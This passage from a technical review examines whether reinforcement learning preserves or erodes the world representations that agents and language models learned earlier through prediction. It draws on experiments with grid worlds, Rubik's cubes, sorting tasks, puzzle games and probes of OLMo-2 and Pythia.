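Subtracting the value doesn't change the policy gradient on average, so it helps because training uses limited samples. If a batch contains no visits to the door without the key, raw returns can push the agent strongly towards always moving right at the door. The agent then collects even fewer examples that would correct the habit.

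Suau tested this in three small grid worlds, with ten training runs per method. Agents trained on advantages did well both in the original tasks and in versions that forced them off their usual paths, while agents trained on returns did poorly in the altered versions. In one task, a green or purple signal told the agent where to go. The return-trained agent learned to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. It then largely ignored the signal and relied on its position to determine where to go, which fails if something pushes it onto the other path.

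Many agents that use advantages may still lack this protection, because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. Suppose a batch contains only visits to the door with the key, and the skilled agent moves right in 90% of them. Moving right has an advantage of 0.006 and moving left has one of −0.044. Rescaling changes these to about 0.33 and −3, so the routine case again has a substantial effect. In Suau's experiments, rescaling led to poor performance in the altered Key2Door task. Larger batches helped return-trained agents in two of the three tasks but made little difference in the coloured-signal task. All three tasks were designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex ones.

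A sequence predictor trained only on skilled play can develop similar blind spots, but an agent that learns only from its current behaviour sees fewer of the informative exceptions as it improves. Methods that reuse experience from many earlier policies reduce this risk.

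## Models trained first to predict and then for reward

Language-model agents first learn to predict text and later learn from reward, for instance by writing code that passes tests. Much of what such an agent represents about the world may therefore form before reward training begins. The question is whether reward training preserves, sharpens or erases that representation.

Measuring how reward training changed a model's representations requires probing the model both before and after that training. Suppose a probe reads the positions of objects from the finished agent's activity with 90% accuracy. If the same method scored 60% just before reward training, reward training probably improved the representation. If it scored 98%, reward training damaged the representation, and if it scored 90%, reward training changed little. A network with random weights is the wrong baseline here because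 it shows only the combined effect of both training stages.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, on data without subgoal labels. Before any reward training, linear probes could identify the current subgoal from the network's deeper layers about half the time. Someone who first probed the network after reward training might have wrongly concluded that it had learned about subgoals from that training.

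Both probes also have to use the same situations because an agent's own behaviour can affect the score, as in the robot-hand experiment. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore probes on random play as well as on the agent's own play.

### Rubik's Cubes

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) varied what transformers learned about a Rubik's Cube before reward training. They used the 2×2×2 cube, with 24 coloured squares, and the ordinary 3×3×3 cube, with 54. The transformers received the colours of a scrambled cube, followed by moves, but never the cube's later states, so they had to infer the effect of each move, much as Othello-GPT does.

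One group of networks learned only to predict the next move of a shortest solution. A second group first learned to predict the colour of every square after each move in a random series, and then learned to predict the solution moves. A third group learned to predict moves and colours together, using only the solutions.

Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately in the two groups that had learned to predict colours, which is unsurprising because their training required them to report the state. The interventions are more informative because they test whether the networks use that state to choose moves. The researchers replaced the encoded cube with another that was equally far from solved but shared no good next move with the original. The networks trained to predict colours switched more often to a move that suited the new cube, so their choices depended more on the encoded state.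 The third group saw no random moves, so more varied experience can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. The network makes several attempts at each problem and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it solved the cube and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 test cubes that the networks solved within three moves of the shortest solution. The last two columns compare two uses of the second half of the training data.

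| What the network learned to predict | First half of data | Second half: more prediction | Second half: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colours, then moves | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
| Colours and moves together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

Reward training helped more than further training on prediction in every group, but most of the difference between groups existed before reward training. Reward training raised each group's score by 15% to 19% of its starting score.

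Gupta and colleagues trained 41 networks per cube size with different amounts of colour prediction, keeping the later stages fixed. A 2×2×2 network trained without colour prediction solved 0.01% of cubes both before and after GRPO, while the one trained with the most improved from 12.9% to 37.7%. GRPO has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails, and the first network almost never succeeded.

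The correlation between probe accuracy before reward training and improvement from that training was 0.80 across the 2×2×2 networks and 0.35 across the 3×3×3 networks. Leaving out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.84. The researchers justify the exclusion by those networks' unusual behaviour, but it makes the 3×3×3 result look stronger than it is. On the 3×3×3 cube, the networks with the poorest representations gained an average of 5.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 6.0 gained by those with the best.

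More colour prediction also made the networks better at solving cubes before reward training began. A network that solves more cubes gets more rewards to learn from, so these correlations can't separate the effect of a better representation from that of a better starting policy. They also don't show how reward training changes the representation, which would require probing the same networks again afterwards.

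### Learning to sort from reward alone

*Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (Bhalla, Fan and colleagues, 2025) provides a contrast, because its agents had no earlier predictive training. They were 475 small transformers trained with PPO to sort lists of six or eight symbols by swapping neighbours. An agent earned 1 when the list was in order and lost 0.001 for each swap that left it unsorted. The symbols stood for numbers, but the input did not reveal their values, so the agents had to learn the order from reward.

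The researchers varied the embedding dimension, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol, from 2 to 128. For six symbols, average accuracy reached nearly 100% at a dimension of about 6. The researchers also checked whether the order of the symbols appeared in one row of the network's attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to the output. The share of symbol pairs with weights in the right order, which would be 50% by chance, rose until the dimension reached about 30, then levelled off at 87%, or about 13 of the 15 pairs.

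The larger networks also more consistently followed a simple rule, choosing the swap that matched the largest gap between neighbouring weights. Accurate agents for six symbols did this 76% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among five swaps.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that larger networks form a better world model even after accuracy has stopped improving. But any network that always chooses a correct swap, however small, must have the order encoded in its policy. In the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, the only correct swap is between 4 and 3, and a similar list exists for every pair of consecutive numbers. Larger networks showed the order more plainly in their attention weights. The researchers didn't edit those weights to see whether the choice of swap would change, so the evidence that agents use this ordering is correlational.

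The experiment shows that a model can learn a relation from reward when that relation is absent from the input. It provides little evidence about transitions, because choosing a correct swap requires only comparing two symbols.

### Language models in unfamiliar games

*Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models benefit from learning a game's transitions before learning from reward. It used text versions of Sokoban, FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole) and 4×4 Sudoku.

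In their method, called SPA, a model first plays the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one before it acts. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states, train the model on the corrected text, and then train it for reward with PPO. They also add the coordinates of important objects to the text, which makes the board easier for a language model to read.

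The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights. "Best of 8" counts a puzzle as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training on the game | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, best of 8 | FrozenLake, one attempt | FrozenLake, best of 8 | Sudoku, one attempt | Sudoku, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 | 1.6 | 11.3 |
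| Reward | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reward, with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 39.1 | 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 94.9 |

Coordinates account for most of SPA's advantage over plain reward training in Sokoban, so the fairer comparison is between the last two rows. Transition training made a much larger difference in FrozenLake. The benefit disappeared when the researchers hid the descriptions and predictions of states during this training. Training on the model's own uncorrected predictions was worse than skipping it, with a single-attempt score of 39.2% in Sokoban. The benefit therefore came from accurate information about the game, and practice with the required format wasn't enough.

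The knowledge was also specific to the game. A model trained on Sokoban solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles, slightly fewer than the 17.2% solved by the same model without training on either game.

Plain reward training improved single attempts in Sokoban and FrozenLake but often reduced the best-of-8 score. In FrozenLake, that score fell for all four of the small models that Chen and colleagues trained. They interpret the drop as a failure to build broader knowledge of the world. It could also mean that the models' attempts had become more alike, which lowers the chance that one of eight succeeds even if the models have lost no knowledge. Success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

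*Agent Learning via Early Experience* also found that agents did better after the same reward training if they had first learned from their own interactions with the environment, for example by learning to predict the results of their actions.

### When the reward is for predicting

A direct test of dynamics compares how well a model predicts the results of actions before and after reward training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports such a comparison for tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer. The model correctly predicted 69.9% of the computer's responses before reward training and 78.3% after.

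The model also used these predictions. In one task, it predicted that changing a mail program's routing settings would fail, because the program rejects unknown recipients before it checks those settings. The model then changed the list of recipients instead. This is planning in the sense of evaluating a predicted result before acting, but it happened in the model's written reasoning and provides little evidence about its internal activity.

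However, this stage of reinforcement learning trained the model specifically as a world model. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the model predicts the next state and is rewarded for how close its prediction is in meaning to the real one. Rewards for completing tasks come only later. In both methods, the reward carries the same kind of information as a prediction target, so better prediction after such training doesn't show that rewarding success alone would have the same effect.

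### From a belief to a decision

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a game in which they could calculate the ideal belief exactly. A key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In 5% of cases, though, the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer always does. A failed attempt looks the same either way. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

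0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If only one attempt remains after two failures, the key will work with probability 0.43 × 0.8, or 34%, and the hammer with probability 57%. The best choice is to switch to the hammer whenever the belief exceeds about 44%.

The researchers trained small transformers to predict 9 million games by a player who switched tools with exactly the ideal probability, then trained the same networks with GRPO.

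| | Ideal belief that the lock has changed | Chance of choosing the hammer before reward | Chance of choosing the hammer after reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| After two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |

Before reward training, an observer could read the belief from the network's choices. After it, the choices were better but no longer matched the belief. The theory of sufficient summaries predicts this for outputs, because the best action depends only on whether the belief is above or below 44%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't look inside the networks, which may still encode the full probability and convert it into a firmer choice.

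Reward can also suppress useful behaviour that a network has seldom seen. When the researchers limited early switching to at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures in the prediction data, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reward training instead cut the small probability that the networks had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The earlier runs therefore failed because they had too few successes to learn from, which may also be why reward did not help the weakest 2×2×2 cube networks.

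### Probing the same model before and after

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, come closer to the comparison needed here. Their prompts assign a one-word task to each of several names, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. They test whether a probe can read the right answer from the model's activity.

Researchers tested four published versions of OLMo-2-7B: the original predictor, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and a final version trained on reward. Probe accuracy rose from 78.7% to 95.3% after training on example answers, then levelled off. Wrong answers in 400 trials fell from 194 to 58 at that stage, then to 49 after preference training and 48 after reward training. To isolate the effect of reward, the final version should be compared with the one just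 before it. Comparing it with the original predictor could credit reward with an improvement that came almost entirely from training on example answers, which is still training to predict.

The ability declined in a second model, which was trained with GRPO to write code. With ten pairs in the prompt, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model and left unchanged fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79.2%. Another set of refitted probes showed no clear trend. Part of the unchanged probe's drop must therefore reflect a change in how the model encoded the information rather than a loss of it.

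This is evidence of modest erosion in one training run, and it concerns facts stated in the prompt. Tracking a state that changes with each action is harder, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model can predict such changes.

### How much of the network changes

The jet-engine experiment froze the predictive encoder, so reward couldn't alter it. Reward training of language models usually leaves every weight free to change, but many barely change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reward training. In the four models that learned from rewards for their own outputs, 68.5% to 86% of the weights were effectively unchanged. Training on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

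Some of this stability comes from rounding. The models store weights in a 16-bit format, and *The Path Not Taken* (2025) explains that an update disappears if it is too small to reach the next number the format can hold. The rounding exaggerates a real tendency of reward training to make small changes.

A small change in weights can produce a large change in what a model does. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model's maths by training just 13 parameters. Even when 68.5% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model stay the same, about 2.2 billion change. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly through the layers, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers. Neither result shows whether the changed weights had encoded anything about the world.

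Tests of old abilities are more informative. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. When both methods reached the same level of new skill, reward training preserved old abilities better than training on example answers. They favour the explanation that a model trained for reward learns from its own outputs, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it already does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the difference to learning from the model's own outputs.

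Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model forgot more the further its output probabilities on the new task moved from the original ones. In a simple image task, a network trained on example answers chosen to keep this shift as small as possible forgot even less than one trained on reward, so reward training is not uniquely good at preserving knowledge.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for retention inside a model of the same size. They identified 297 attention heads, 51.6% of the total, that mattered for answering chemistry questions. The corresponding set included 52% of the original heads after training on example answers, and 68% after further training on reward.

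The original set covers about half the network, so these percentages should also be compared with chance. A random set as large as the reward-trained model's would include about 51% of the original set, and one as large as the other model's would include about 46%. The reward-trained model's overlap is clearly above chance, while the other model's is only slightly above it. The reward-trained model's output probabilities had also moved further from the original ones than the other model's had, contrary to what Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation would suggest. The study covers a single model and task.

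### Large models and small copies

One commenter in the dispute over the "win" button expected a large language model to keep most of its knowledge of the world after reward training. The commenter expected much more of that knowledge to be lost in a small, fast model distilled from the large one for the same job, meaning one trained to imitate its outputs.

The evidence on retention broadly supports the first expectation for the amounts of reward training that researchers have studied. It doesn't show what would happen if training continued until the network converged, the case the commenter first had in mind. The evidence that a model's size protects its knowledge is weaker. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 95.2% of weights stayed the same in a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 81.4% in a related model with 8 billion. But both models had learned from a fixed set of preferences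 between answers, so the comparison doesn't test reward earned through a model's own actions.

The second expectation remains largely untested. In their image task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on the outputs of a reward-trained one, and it retained old abilities as well as its teacher did. Imitation therefore need not destroy knowledge. But this network had started with the same predictive training as its teacher. A small model starting from random weights would learn only what it could infer from its teacher's outputs. If those outputs were only the actions for one job, nothing in its training would lead it to learn facts that never affect those actions.

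Small models may also lack the capacity for some representations. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed Pythia, a family of sequence predictors, for the right name-task pair. The probes found it reliably in the versions with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, but not in those with 160 million and 410 million. If a small distilled copy failed the same test, the cause might be its size rather than distillation. A fair experiment would distil a large agent into a small model and compare it with an equally small model trained on general prediction, probing both for facts about the environment that the agent's job doesn't require.
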